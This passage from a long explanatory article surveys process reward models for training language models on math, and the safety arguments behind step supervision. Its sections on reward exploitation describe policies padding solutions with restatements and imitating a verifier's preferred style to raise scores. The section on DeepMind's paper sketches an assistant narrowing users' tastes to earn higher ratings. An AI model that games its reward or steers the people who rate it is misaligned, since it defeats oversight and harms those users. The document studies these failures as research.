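Here $a_h$ is step *h* of a solution, $s_h$ is the problem and all earlier steps, and $\pi(a_h\mid s_h)$ is the probability that the policy writes that step. The *advantage* $A_h$ estimates how much better the solution went after that step than solutions usually go from $s_h$. Training makes the step more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

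### One reward at the end or one after each step

The simplest reward is 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. In the simplest form of the method, this reward brings back the credit-assignment problem. Solution C to the egg problem earns 0, which counts against its correct first step as well as its mistake. The error averages out over many samples, because solutions that start with 16 − 3 = 13 succeed more often than most. But this takes a lot of samples, and when a solution fails at the last of fifty steps, the 0 also counts against the 49 correct ones.

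Rewarding each step separately could reinforce the subtraction and penalise only the step 13 × 2 = 26. The main potential benefit is therefore that the model learns faster from the same number of solutions.

Math-Shepherd tested this with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can move the policy. PPO usually trains a second network to predict the reward still to come, so it can spread some credit over the steps even when the only reward comes at the end. That final reward usually comes from an ORM that scores the finished solution, but Math-Shepherd uses the PRM to give a reward at the end of every step.

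The researchers trained two models with 7 billion parameters and compared PPO with a simpler method, fine-tuning each model on the best of its own solutions. The accuracies, in per cent, when each model wrote one solution from its likeliest tokens, were:

| Training | Llama 2, GSM8K | Llama 2, MATH | Mistral, GSM8K | Mistral, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 66.6 | 19.2 | 77.9 | 28.6 |
| Fine-tuning on own solutions | 68.5 | 19.9 | 79.0 | 29.9 |
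| PPO with an ORM | 70.8 | 20.8 | 81.8 | 31.3 |
| PPO with step rewards | 73.2 | 21.6 | 84.1 | 33.0 |

Step rewards scored highest in all four columns, beating the ORM by 0.8 to 2.4 points. PPO with the ORM achieved about three-fifths to two-thirds of the improvement from step rewards in each column. The comparison also omits a natural baseline, PPO with a direct check of the final answer. The ORM only predicts whether an answer is right, so part of the PRM's lead could come from a weak ORM rather than from rewarding steps.

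### Why a fixed verifier falls behind

After this training, Mistral scored 41.1% on MATH500 when the Math-Shepherd verifier alone selected its answers, compared with 42.3% with majority voting. The researchers thought the verifier was too weak for the improved policy and suggested alternating between training the policy and training the verifier.

Reinforcement learning also selects for mistakes that the verifier misses. Suppose half of a policy's errors are arithmetic slips, which the verifier nearly always detects, and half are omissions like the forgotten muffins, which it usually misses. Training removes the slips because they lower the reward. Most of the remaining errors are omissions, so the same verifier now misses most errors. Meanwhile, the policy's solutions become less like the ones the verifier was trained on.

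### What a step reward should measure

Math-Shepherd's labels reflect the chance of reaching the right answer from a step. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) argued that this is the wrong quantity to reward because it mixes the value of the step with the value of the position before it.

A search that ranks partial solutions by their chance of success can keep a harmful step and drop a very helpful one. Suppose the policy succeeds 60% of the time from position X, and the next step lowers this to 55%. From position Y, it succeeds 20% of the time, and the next step raises this to 40%. If the search has to choose between them, it keeps the step from X because 55% is higher than 40%. If it can hold only a few partial solutions, it may keep only steps from X and drop all those from Y. The changes of −0.05 and +0.20 come from an example by Setlur and colleagues.

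Rewarding each step by the chance of success creates another problem in training, because a policy can collect more reward by writing more steps. Three useful steps scored at 0.9 each total 2.7, while ten restatements of the question scored at 0.8 each total 8. When Setlur and colleagues rewarded steps by a strong model's chance of success from that point, the trained policies only rephrased the question and never solved it.

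They proposed rewarding *progress*, the change that a step makes to the chance of success:

$$A^{\mu}(s_h,a_h)=Q^{\mu}(s_h,a_h)-V^{\mu}(s_h).$$

$V^{\mu}(s_h)$ is the chance that some model μ, the *prover*, reaches the right answer before the policy writes step *h*, and $Q^{\mu}(s_h,a_h)$ is the chance after it. A restatement changes nothing and earns about 0. Over a whole solution, each step's chance "after" is the next step's chance "before", so the terms cancel and leave

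$$\sum_{h=1}^{H}A^{\mu}(s_h,a_h)=R-V^{\mu}(s_1),$$

where *R* is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise. Padding can't raise this total.

Jia and colleagues proved that maximising the progress measured by any prover leads to the same best policy as maximising the original reward. In practice, errors in the progress estimates and gaps in the data used to make them weaken this guarantee. They also constructed a case in which maximising the chance of success instead of progress produces a policy that scores at least a third of a point below the best one, on a scale from 0 to 1. Math-Shepherd rewarded steps in roughly this way, and its policies still improved.

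### Choosing the model that measures progress

The policy itself is a poor choice of prover for training. A policy gradient already credits each step with its advantage under the current policy, and adding the same quantity again leaves the direction of the update unchanged. The prover has to be a different model, and a suitable one notices the difference between good and bad steps. These invented figures show three provers judging a correct first step and a slip:

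| Prover | Chance before | After 16 − 3 = 13 | After 16 − 3 = 12 | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too weak | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.01 | +0.01 and −0.01 |
| Suitable | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.10 | +0.20 and −0.30 |
| Too strong | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.97 | +0.01 and −0.01 |

A strong prover recovers from the policy's mistake nearly every time, much as a strong completer makes rollout labels unreliable. Setlur and colleagues proved, for an idealised learner with exact values, that the policy improves more when the prover's judgements of the policy's steps vary widely, and less when the prover ranks those steps in the opposite order from the policy. A prover weaker than the policy can give widely varying judgements without reversing the policy's ranking.

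One convenient prover is the policy itself, given *K* attempts and a perfect check of the answer. If the policy succeeds from a point with probability *Q*, this prover succeeds with probability $1-(1-Q)^K$. If two steps leave the policy with a 5% and a 15% chance of success, the prover's chances with *K* = 4 are 19% and 48%, so a gap of 10 points becomes 29. With *K* = 32, they are 81% and 99%, and the gap shrinks to 19.

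The full method keeps the usual credit for the final answer and adds progress to it, so that step *h* counts as

$$Q^{\pi}(s_h,a_h)+\alpha A^{\mu}(s_h,a_h),$$

where π is the policy and α sets the weight. In the example with positions X and Y, using one model for both terms and α = 1, the harmful step scores 0.55 − 0.05 = 0.50 and the helpful one scores 0.40 + 0.20 = 0.60. Setlur and colleagues call a verifier that predicts the progress term a *process advantage verifier* (PAV). They trained it on rollouts from the prover.

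A toy experiment isolated the effect of rewarding progress. A small network had to write a sequence containing five hidden numbers in order. Learning was about ten times as efficient when the network was rewarded for progress as well as for completing the set, rather than for completion alone, but only with provers of medium strength.

### Search and training with progress rewards

For search, Setlur and colleagues used Google's Gemma models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, fine-tuned on MATH. Their beam search generated three continuations of each partial solution and ranked them by the combined score. This search was over 8% more accurate than using an ORM to choose among the same number of finished solutions. The paper's abstract reports that it was 1.5 to 5 times more compute-efficient, while the detailed results give 10 times for the two smaller models and 5 times for the largest.

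That comparison changes both the score and the search method. A cleaner comparison uses beam search both with and without the progress term. On the 9-billion-parameter model, the PAV still needed about an eighth of the computation that beam search needed without the term. A prover that made four attempts worked better than one that made two or 32. For the largest policy, the 9-billion-parameter model was a better prover than the 27-billion-parameter model.

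The advantage of searching may not hold for other PRMs. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025) found that several kinds of tree search did no better than best-of-N while using much more compute. The PRM in those experiments estimated the chance of success poorly, and it became less reliable as solutions grew longer.

Setlur and colleagues trained the two smaller Gemma models with the combined reward and with outcome rewards alone. The combined reward gave over 7% higher test accuracy and, with the 2-billion-parameter model, reached the same accuracy about six times as fast. The policies soon became stronger than their provers, but the fixed PAVs continued to help. Training used the outcome reward throughout, which may explain why these verifiers remained useful for longer than Math-Shepherd's.

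Progress rewards also kept the policy's solutions varied. With 64 or more attempts per problem, the policy trained on outcomes alone was less likely to find a right answer than the model before reinforcement learning, probably because its attempts had become too similar. The policy trained with PAVs did better at every number of attempts up to 128. It solved some problems that the original model had failed to solve in 256 attempts.

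These are the strongest gains from step rewards discussed here, but they come from small models and one family of problems. Training each verifier also takes many rollouts, and Setlur and colleagues had no automatic way to choose a good prover as the policy improved.

### Step rewards without step labels

Lu and colleagues had found likely errors by looking for sudden drops in an ORM's score. An *implicit PRM* builds the same idea into the way the verifier computes its score. It starts as a copy of a language model, and its score for a whole solution *y* to a problem *x* is

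$$r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(a_h\mid s_h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_h\mid s_h)}.$$

Here $\pi_\phi$ is the copy being trained, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original, and β sets the scale. Training raises $r(y)$ when the final answer is right and lowers it when the answer is wrong. The probability of a solution is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so the logarithm splits the score into one term per step. Those terms can serve as step rewards.

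In solution C with β = 1, the step 16 − 3 = 13 scores log 1 = 0 if both models give it the same probability. If the trained copy gives 13 × 2 = 26 a fifth of the original's probability, that step scores log 0.2 = −1.61. The total is −1.61, all of it from the second step, although nobody labelled that step. The usual conversion turns this total into a 17% chance that the answer is right.

PRIME, a 2025 training method, uses an implicit PRM in reinforcement learning and keeps retraining it on the policy's newest solutions. The retraining requires only an answer key, so the verifier can keep up with the policy, unlike Math-Shepherd's. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey, says that a PRM of this kind lowers development costs and reduces exploitation of the reward. But the labels come from final answers, so solutions like E still push the verifier towards approving bad steps.

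### DeepSeek-R1

In *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek showed how much training could improve a policy without any step scores. Several of the company's staff had worked on Math-Shepherd, and that paper's first author, Peiyi Wang, also worked on R1.

DeepSeek first trained a version called R1-Zero, starting from its large base model and using only two rewards, one for a right answer and one for the required format. Programs checked both. On the 2024 AIME competition, accuracy with one attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and majority voting raised it to 86.7%. During training, the model began to write much longer solutions and learned to re-examine its work and try other approaches without any reward for doing so.

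DeepSeek had tried PRMs early in the project and abandoned them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarises its reasons:

- In general reasoning, it is hard to define what counts as one step.
- It is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct.
- A learned process reward inevitably leads to *reward hacking*, in which the policy raises its score without getting better at the task. Retraining the verifier to prevent this complicates the whole process.

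R1-Zero's behaviour supports the first two reasons. In one solution, it squares an equation, writes that it will re-evaluate, and starts again. A rule that labels everything after the first mistake as wrong would penalise this recovery. For the third reason, DeepSeek also rejected ORMs in reasoning tasks, so that objection applies to learned rewards in general.

R1-Zero's steps were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, problems that checking the answer could not detect. For the final R1 model, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the right language, which slightly lowered performance. R1-Zero shows that a strong base model can learn to reason without a PRM, but not whether a good PRM would have made the learning faster or the reasoning sounder.

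### What answer rewards already contain

DeepSeek trained R1 with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which dispenses with PPO's second network. For each problem, the policy writes a group of solutions, 16 in R1's case. If solution *i* earns reward $r_i$, every token in it gets the advantage

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma},$$

where $\bar r$ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Nothing in this formula refers to steps. Yet one can argue that GRPO already contains an implicit process reward, because solutions in a group may share their opening steps. If a set *S* of solutions shares a step, the advantages applied to that step add up to

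$$\sum_{i\in S}A_i=|S|\,\frac{\bar r_S-\bar r}{\sigma},$$

where $\bar r_S$ is the mean reward of those solutions. Suppose 6 of 16 solutions to the egg problem are right, or 37.5%. If eight of them open with 16 − 3 = 13 and five of those eight are right, or 62.5%, the shared step gets a net push upwards. The fraction $\bar r_S$ is exactly the soft label that Math-Shepherd would compute from eight rollouts. (Real implementations also limit updates and may adjust for length, so the match is approximate.)

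The argument is strongest for short solutions with few ways to begin. In a long solution, the wording soon diverges, so most later steps occur in only one member of the group and get their labels from a single rollout. GRPO therefore assigns credit correctly on average but noisily, and a good PRM could still reduce the noise.

The theorem by Jia and colleagues, described earlier, gives a more general reason to think that answers are enough, but it has several conditions. The data must exist before learning starts and must cover every position and step that the new policy is likely to use. The total reward must be a sum of step rewards, and the set of candidate reward functions must contain the true one.

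This last condition is hard to meet for text. The theorem is powerful when many routes lead to the same position, as in a maze, because every solution that passes through that position provides evidence about it. In a language model, the position is everything written so far, and only one route leads to it. If a new policy is twice as likely as the old one to write each of ten steps, it is $2^{10}=1{,}024$ times as likely to produce the whole solution. The last position contains the whole solution, so the coverage factor is also 1,024. The theorem is therefore less reassuring about language models than its main result suggests. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that for token-by-token text their coverage measure essentially reduces to the one for whole solutions.

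### How policies exploit step scores

Experiments by Agrawal, Liu and Huang (*VeriGate*, 2026) support DeepSeek's worry about reward hacking. The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. In one set of runs, they replaced the answer check with the product of the step scores from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, one of the best open PRMs at finding errors. The smaller model ended at 31.2% accuracy on GSM8K, compared with 71.1% under ordinary GRPO.

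During a training run on hard problems, the PRM's scores rose quickly while the share of right answers stayed nearly flat. One solution to a geometry problem had neat, numbered steps and received a high score, but its answer was wrong. The policy had learned to write in the style that the PRM scores highly. Math-Shepherd's PRM, a different verifier, gave an average score of only 0.03 to solutions that averaged 0.51 under the Qwen PRM.

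The larger policy lost little accuracy with the same PRM reward. It scored 92.0% on GSM8K, against 92.3% with ordinary GRPO, and averaged about one point lower across six tests. Exploitation is therefore a serious risk but, at least in short training runs, not the certainty that DeepSeek's wording implies.

### Letting the checked answer decide

Agrawal and colleagues' method, VeriGate, uses the PRM only when the answer check gives no information. If every solution in a GRPO group is wrong, all the rewards equal the mean, so every advantage is 0 and the policy learns nothing from the answers. If a policy solves a problem with probability *p*, all *G* solutions in a group are wrong with probability $(1-p)^G$, which is 44% at *p* = 5% and *G* = 16. Before training, the smaller Qwen model got no right answer on 45.6% of the MATH problems and on 82.9% of a harder set.

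When a group contains both right and wrong answers, VeriGate is ordinary GRPO. When all the answers are wrong, it gives each step the sum of the PRM's scores for that step and all later ones in the same solution:

$$c_{i,j}=\sum_{k=j}^{S_i}r_{i,k},\qquad A_{i,j}=\frac{c_{i,j}-\bar c}{\sigma(c)}.$$

Here $r_{i,k}$ is the score of step *k* in solution *i*, $S_i$ is the number of steps in that solution, and $\bar c$ and σ(*c*) are the mean and standard deviation of *c* over all steps in the group. Suppose the group has two solutions, C with step scores of 0.9 and 0.2, and D with step scores of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1. The sums from each step to the end are 1.1 and 0.2 for C, and 1.1, 0.2 and 0.1 for D, with a mean of 0.54. Both correct first steps therefore get positive advantages, and all the later steps get negative ones.

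Agrawal and colleagues prove that adding the same amount to every sum, or multiplying every sum by the same positive number, leaves the advantages unchanged, so a policy gains nothing by shifting all the sums equally. It could still gain by padding a solution with extra steps. If the scores lie between 0 and 1, the first of sixteen poor steps scored 0.3 each has a sum of 4.8, while the first of four good steps scored 0.95 each has a sum of 3.8.

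For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | AMC | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer check, ordinary GRPO | 71.1 | 39.8 | 15.1 | 24.8 |
| Answer check, improved GRPO (Dr. GRPO) | 71.8 | 44.4 | 15.7 | 26.6 |
| Product of step scores | 31.2 | 14.2 | 3.6 | 10.0 |
| Product of step scores, gated | 71.0 | 39.6 | 25.3 | 26.7 |
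| VeriGate without the gate | 67.7 | 34.0 | 7.2 | 21.7 |
| VeriGate | 72.1 | 41.6 | 27.7 | 27.8 |

The gate accounts for most of the difference between the PRM methods. Adding it raised the average by 16.7 points for the product and by 6.1 points for VeriGate's step credit. With the gate, VeriGate's more detailed credit averaged only about one point higher than the product.

The paper's headline gains, about 20% for the smaller model and 12% for the larger one, are averages of relative improvements. In percentage points, VeriGate beat ordinary GRPO by 3.0 with the smaller model and 1.6 with the larger one. The largest contribution to the 12% comes from AIME, where the larger model's accuracy rose from 6.7% to 10.0%, or one more problem out of 30. With the smaller model, VeriGate beat Dr. GRPO, which uses no PRM, by 1.2 points but trailed it on MATH500.

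The gate is meant to help on hard problems, but the evidence that it does is mixed. Agrawal and colleagues report that the share of problems without any right answer fell faster with VeriGate. However, in their test with two PRMs, the policy trained with VeriGate had an average answer reward of 0.016, compared with 0.017 for the policy trained on the product of step scores.

Yan, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *ConsensusBench*, avoid a trained PRM altogether. They collect right solutions from several models and have GPT-5.2 list the intermediate results that these solutions share. During training, a program counts how many of these results appear in a new solution, which updates the matching idea behind DIVERSE. In one version, the reward is

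$$r=\max\{\text{Acc},\,\text{NCR}\},$$

where Acc is 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise, and NCR is the fraction of shared results that the solution reaches. Suppose the shared results for the egg problem are 7 eggs used and 9 eggs sold. Solution D finds the 7 but not the 9, so it earns 0.5 where an answer check would give 0. Solution B never computes the 7, but its answer is right and it earns 1. An alternative version that averages Acc and NCR would give B only 0.75 for taking another valid route.

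Yan and colleagues report higher accuracy than GRPO-style training on all their tests. However, under the maximum rule, a wrong solution that reaches every shared result gets as much reward as a right one.

### Rewards for sounder reasoning

Accuracy may be the wrong place to look for the benefit of step rewards. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, trained models to choose chess moves, because a chess engine can check the claims made along the way. They first taught each model to write its analysis in a fixed format, such as a candidate move followed by the chance of winning after it. A program could then extract every claim and compare it with the engine's evaluation. For the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B, they found:

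| Training | Best move chosen (%) | Average error in claimed chance of winning | Chosen move matches own analysis (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format only | 21.2 | 0.310 | 96.1 |
| GRPO on the chosen move | 53.4 | 0.452 | 72.1 |
| GRPO on the move and the claims | 53.6 | 0.218 | 97.8 |

When training rewarded only the move, accuracy more than doubled but the written analysis got worse. The model often chose a different move from the one its analysis rated best. Rewarding the claims as well repaired the analysis but barely raised accuracy. Kim and colleagues saw the same pattern on GSM8K, where training on answers alone raised accuracy but made the arithmetic in the steps worse.

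This fits DeepMind's finding that the choice of supervision affected trace error more than final-answer error. Scoring steps with an engine also avoids the weakness of a learned PRM, since the engine's evaluations stay fixed and the policy has no learned preferences to imitate. However, the method requires a domain where a program can check the steps, and the reasoning must be in a format that the program can read.

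### What developers disclose

In published research, the standard reward for training models to reason is now an outcome reward, which is based on checking the final answer. Yan and colleagues describe outcome rewards as the dominant approach, and *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a survey by Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), attributes much of the recent progress in mathematics and code to them. DeepSeek-R1 is the best-documented example of a leading model whose developers tried process reward models (PRMs) and gave them up.

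It is not publicly known whether the leading closed models of 2026 learn from step scores. The success of answer rewards in mathematics is a poor guide to training on other tasks. Yang and colleagues point out that creative writing, open-ended questions and long tasks with many actions often have no single answer to check, and that researchers already use learned reward models and language-model judges for them. When a learned score is wrong on those tasks, the developer has no answer key to use instead.

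## Why these verifiers were built and what they owe to safety research

Many important tasks have no answer key, which is one reason some safety researchers wanted to supervise the steps of an AI system's work. Other researchers wanted to score steps because doing so might raise accuracy on mathematics problems, which do have answer keys. Both aims motivated DeepMind's 2022 paper and OpenAI's 2023 paper. Later researchers used the methods mostly to raise accuracy.

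### Ought's case for supervising the process

In April 2022, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun set out the safety argument in Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*. Ought was building an AI research assistant called Elicit. The essay places AI systems on a spectrum. At one end, developers adjust every part of a system to improve a single final result. At the other, they divide the task into steps that people understand, and they supervise each step directly.

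One of the essay's examples is a review of the evidence on whether iron supplements would help a particular person. The reviewer clarifies the question, searches for studies, discards the weak ones and summarises the rest. Nobody can look up the right answer, but a person can check whether the reviewer did each step properly.

Stuhlmüller and Byun's first reason for preferring process supervision is that systems trained on outcomes will tend to get good at persuasion before they get good at policy. Developers can easily measure whether a video keeps people watching or whether a short conversation persuades someone, but measuring the results of a policy or a thirty-year forecast is hard or impossible. Dividing long tasks into short ones that people can judge might correct this imbalance in abilities.

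Their second reason is that any measure of outcomes is an imperfect substitute for what people want. A capable enough system trained to score well on such a measure would eventually use whatever means was easiest, which could include tampering with sensors or corrupting institutions. People might avoid this if they understood each part of the system and judged it by how well it did its own job.

Both reasons depend on process-based systems performing well enough for people to use them. Stuhlmüller and Byun warned that outcome training tends to displace process-based approaches. Developers can usually improve a system's final result by training all its meaningful parts together on that result, but the parts then lose their separate meanings. This had already happened in computer vision and language processing. Stuhlmüller and Byun hoped that impressive results from process supervision would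 change what researchers preferred to work on, so the safety argument included better performance as an explicit goal from the start.

Some readers of Ought's essay were not convinced. One doubted that developers would keep the parts separate when training them together gave better results. Another thought that a system trained for a known outcome in a known environment might be easier to predict than an equally capable program with thousands of lines of human-written code. If so, this reader argued, people should spend their limited time specifying the outcome better.

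The essay credits any new ideas mainly to Paul Christiano and Jon Uesato. Christiano had co-written a 2018 paper on *iterated amplification*, a proposal to train models on hard questions by splitting each question into easier ones. Uesato was the first author of DeepMind's paper, which appeared seven months after the essay.

### Step supervision for the sake of accuracy

Training on intermediate steps is older than this debate, and Uesato and colleagues trace it to work on tasks such as sorting lists of numbers. Neural Turing Machines (2014) learned these tasks from the final output alone, while Neural Programmer-Interpreters (2015) learned to imitate every step of a program. This required more detailed training data, but the models generalised better. By 2022, researchers had also trained language models on the steps of artificial reasoning problems whose correct steps a program could write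 out. These projects used steps as examples to copy and did not train a separate model to score them.

DIVERSE, which did score steps, appeared in June 2022, two months after Ought's essay and before both of the large papers on process supervision. Li and colleagues presented it as building on two earlier methods: prompting a model to write out its steps and taking a majority vote among its answers. Their stated goal was to improve language models' reasoning, and the paper's introduction doesn't mention safety.

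Li and colleagues noticed that step scores could help a person find a mistake. In one of their examples, Mark buys three packs of old cards for $1,800 each and finds cards worth $6,500 in total. One solution gives his profit as $6,500, without subtracting what he paid. The verifier scored the solution's first three steps between 64% and 72% and the last one, which contains the mistake, at 41%. They describe this as a gain in interpretability in addition to better performance. Safety researchers want the same ability to help them supervise systems they don't fully trust.

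### DeepMind's argument about tampering

DeepMind's paper brought the two lines of research together, as the earlier work of its three joint first authors shows. Nate Kushman had written about solving algebra word problems (2014) and about models that learn programs (2016). Uesato and Ramana Kumar had each led a 2020 paper on AI systems that tamper with their own feedback.

The methods also came from both safety research and work to raise accuracy. Uesato and colleagues took the distinction between process and outcome from Ought's essay and from informal discussion. They wrote that, to their knowledge, theirs was the first empirical paper to discuss it. They took the outcome reward model from OpenAI's 2021 verifier and weighted voting from DIVERSE, whose GSM8K result was the record they set out to beat.

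These researchers also had both practical and safety motives. In education, a right answer with a confusing explanation may do more harm than good. They hoped that, in the longer term, steps people can follow would help reveal when a system gets good results by deceptive or unethical means.

They also argued that process feedback removes an incentive to tamper. Suppose an assistant takes an action at each time *t* and the user responds with a rating $r_t$. If developers train the assistant to maximise total satisfaction, the action at time *t* gets credit for

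$$r_t+r_{t+1}+\dots+r_T.$$

An action can affect later ratings by changing the user. For example, an assistant might steer people towards tastes that are easier to satisfy. If developers reward each action only with the user's judgement of that action, the credit is just $r_t$, which excludes the action's effect on later ratings.

With invented ratings for a music recommendation, the difference looks like this:

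| Recommendation on day 1 | Rating on day 1 | Rating on each of the next nine days | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suits the user's present taste | 0.7 | 0.7 | 7.0 |
| Narrows the user's taste | 0.6 | 0.9 | 8.7 |

Training on the total favours the recommendation that narrows the user's taste. Training on the day's rating favours the other one.

Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that process feedback doesn't prevent actions that change the user. It only stops training from favouring such actions for their later effects. The argument also assumes that the user judges the action well when it happens. If the user also rated the manipulative recommendation higher on day 1, process feedback would reinforce it.

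Another way to deal with tampering is to revise the outcome measure to penalise each kind as people discover it. Uesato and colleagues object that this works only for tampering that people can detect. It is hard to tell whether a system has influenced someone's preferences, and many small decisions can add up to a large effect.

Process feedback requires people to understand the work. For example, a developer can train a system to design computer chips by measuring each design's power consumption and area, but judging the design process would take detailed expert knowledge. Uesato and colleagues thought that people would need better training or help from AI to make process feedback competitive in general.

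Their experiments could not test the tampering argument, because a model solving GSM8K problems cannot change the answer key or influence the person grading its work. The researchers acknowledged that they could not study some safety problems with this dataset.

### OpenAI's negative alignment tax

Lightman and colleagues also gave two reasons for their work. One was reliability, because a single logical error can ruin a long solution. The other was *alignment*, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. They cited Ought to support the claim that process supervision is inherently safer because it rewards reasoning that people endorse instead of using results as a proxy.

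An *alignment tax* is the performance a developer loses by using a safer method. Companies are under pressure to release the most capable models they can, so they may reject a method that makes their models worse. OpenAI's PRM chose correct answers more often than its ORM, so Lightman and colleagues wrote that process supervision has a *negative* alignment tax, meaning that the safer method also performs better. They hoped this would lead more developers to adopt process supervision. OpenAI limited the claim to mathematics in its announcement, and the researchers wrote that nobody knows how far it extends beyond that.

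The researchers tested only the part of the claim about performance. They measured how often each verifier chose a correct answer, but not whether process supervision made any model safer.

It is also unclear how safer reasoning would differ from correct reasoning in a competition problem. Lightman and colleagues describe reaching a right answer through wrong reasoning as misaligned behaviour, and cite DeepMind's trace-error results as evidence that process supervision reduces it. That is a reasonable use of "misaligned", but a model that mistakenly adds a number of dollars to a number of eggs isn't deceiving anyone. DeepMind's researchers had also warned that written steps may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, especially where it might have an incentive to deceive.

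Whether the tax was negative also depends on what counts as a cost. The 2024 essay *The case for a negative alignment tax* includes extra development and research in its definition of the tax, so the cost of PRM800K's human labels counts. A reader of the essay added that spending money on alignment is still a tax if the same money would buy more capability elsewhere.

OpenAI's paper is closely linked to both lines of research. Karl Cobbe, Vineet Kosaraju and John Schulman worked on the company's 2021 verifier and also co-wrote this paper. In the acknowledgements, Lightman and colleagues thank Uesato and Francis Song, who co-wrote DeepMind's paper. They describe their methods as very similar to DeepMind's, and they trained their ORM in almost the same way as the 2021 verifier. They released the PRM800K labels hoping to encourage alignment research.

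### What the later papers kept and left out

Math-Shepherd appeared seven months after OpenAI's paper and aimed to make models more accurate without the cost of human labels. It repeats OpenAI's first argument for process supervision, that the method gives precise feedback by locating errors, in nearly the same words. It leaves out the alignment advantages that follow in OpenAI's introduction and doesn't cite Ought's essay.

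Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI wrote that process supervision mitigates "misaligned behavior". In the OmegaPRM paper, Luo and colleagues make the same claim with the phrase "incorrect reasoning" instead. Both phrases refer to right answers reached by wrong steps, but only OpenAI's connects them to safety.

Math-Shepherd took much of its experimental design from OpenAI's paper, including the 500 test problems, best-of-N selection and the comparison of a PRM with an ORM and majority voting. It also credits that paper for the rule that scores a solution by its worst step, although OpenAI's main results use the product of the step scores. According to Wang and colleagues' MiPS paper, the OpenAI team had considered both rules and found them equally good.

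Math-Shepherd also uses DIVERSE's weighted vote, and the two papers share an author, Yifei Li, who is the first author of DIVERSE.

Math-Shepherd's method for labelling steps came from Monte Carlo tree search, not from DeepMind's or OpenAI's work on process supervision. Math-Shepherd cites the Go program AlphaGo and two 2006 papers on the technique.

Luo and colleagues took even more from AlphaGo but had to adapt it to language. A Go player has at most 361 possible moves on each turn, but a language model can write an unlimited number of different next steps, so OmegaPRM samples a fixed number of them. A language model can also finish a whole solution with little more computation than it needs to write one step, which makes the binary search for the first error practical. Training only up to the first error and giving priority to convincing wrong answers both came from OpenAI's paper.

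Wang and colleagues describe Math-Shepherd as concurrent and independent work. Liangchen Luo and Yunxuan Li, however, worked on both MiPS and OmegaPRM.

DeepMind's argument about tampering depends on people judging the step itself. Uesato and colleagues point out that labeling a step by its eventual result is still outcome feedback, and rollouts label steps this way. In the music example, the recommendation that narrows the user's taste would get the better label, because rollouts from it would lead to higher total satisfaction. Math-Shepherd, MiPS and OmegaPRM therefore kept the step-by-step form of process supervision but lost the property behind DeepMind's safety argument. This does no harm on mathematics problems, where no step can change the answer key, but it would matter for an assistant whose actions can influence the people who rate it.

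Safety researchers continued to develop the original idea separately. *Thoughts on process based supervision* (2023) traces the idea from Christiano through Ought to the writer Holden Karnofsky. A later note on that essay gives the idea's newer name, *myopic optimization with non-myopic approval*, or MONA. In MONA, training rewards a system only for its next action, but the person who approves the action can consider its long-term effects.

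### Motives, methods and resources

A paper can be independent of safety research in its motive while still relying on it for methods, or for resources such as data and tests. The main works compare as follows:

| Work | Stated motive | Main sources of the method | Data and tests from earlier work |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIVERSE (June 2022) | Accuracy | Majority voting, earlier verifiers and its own matching rule | GSM8K and seven other tests |
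| DeepMind (November 2022) | Accuracy and safety | Ought's distinction, OpenAI's 2021 verifier, DIVERSE's vote | GSM8K |
| OpenAI (May 2023) | Accuracy and safety | DeepMind's comparison, OpenAI's 2021 verifier | MATH |
| Math-Shepherd (December 2023) | Accuracy | Tree search, DIVERSE's vote, DeepMind's and OpenAI's PRMs | GSM8K, OpenAI's 500 MATH problems, PRM800K for comparison |
| MiPS (2024) | Accuracy | Sampled completions, DeepMind's and OpenAI's PRMs | GSM8K, MATH, MBPP |
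| OmegaPRM (2024) | Accuracy | Math-Shepherd and MiPS, AlphaGo, OpenAI's rules for choosing and labelling solutions | GSM8K, OpenAI's 500 MATH problems, PRM800K for comparison |

DIVERSE appears to be independent of safety research in all three respects. Math-Shepherd, MiPS and OmegaPRM are independent in motive and in the main idea behind their labels, but they use the framework of process and outcome reward models established by DeepMind's and OpenAI's papers. Math-Shepherd and OmegaPRM also depend on OpenAI's test set. MiPS probably does too, because it splits MATH into 12,000 training problems and 500 test problems, the same sizes OpenAI used. By 2025, the Qwen team was using both OpenAI's PRM800K and Math-Shepherd's data.

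### Did safety research speed up capabilities?

One possible criticism is that safety researchers made AI more capable by developing and publicising process supervision. People who think AI is advancing too fast would consider this a serious harm. A reader of Ought's essay asked how Ought would answer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom the reader described as wanting researchers to stop publishing all work on capabilities. Another reader thought that position too absolute, but agreed that such work should count as harmful unless there is a good reason for it.

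The best evidence for this criticism is the work that followed OpenAI's paper. DIVERSE and DeepMind's paper had both found little or no gain in accuracy from step labels, so anyone who cared only about accuracy had little reason to pursue them. OpenAI found a clear gain and released its labels. Math-Shepherd cites that gain as a reason to build process reward models and the cost of human labels as the obstacle to remove. OpenAI's paper therefore probably led to some of the later work happening sooner.

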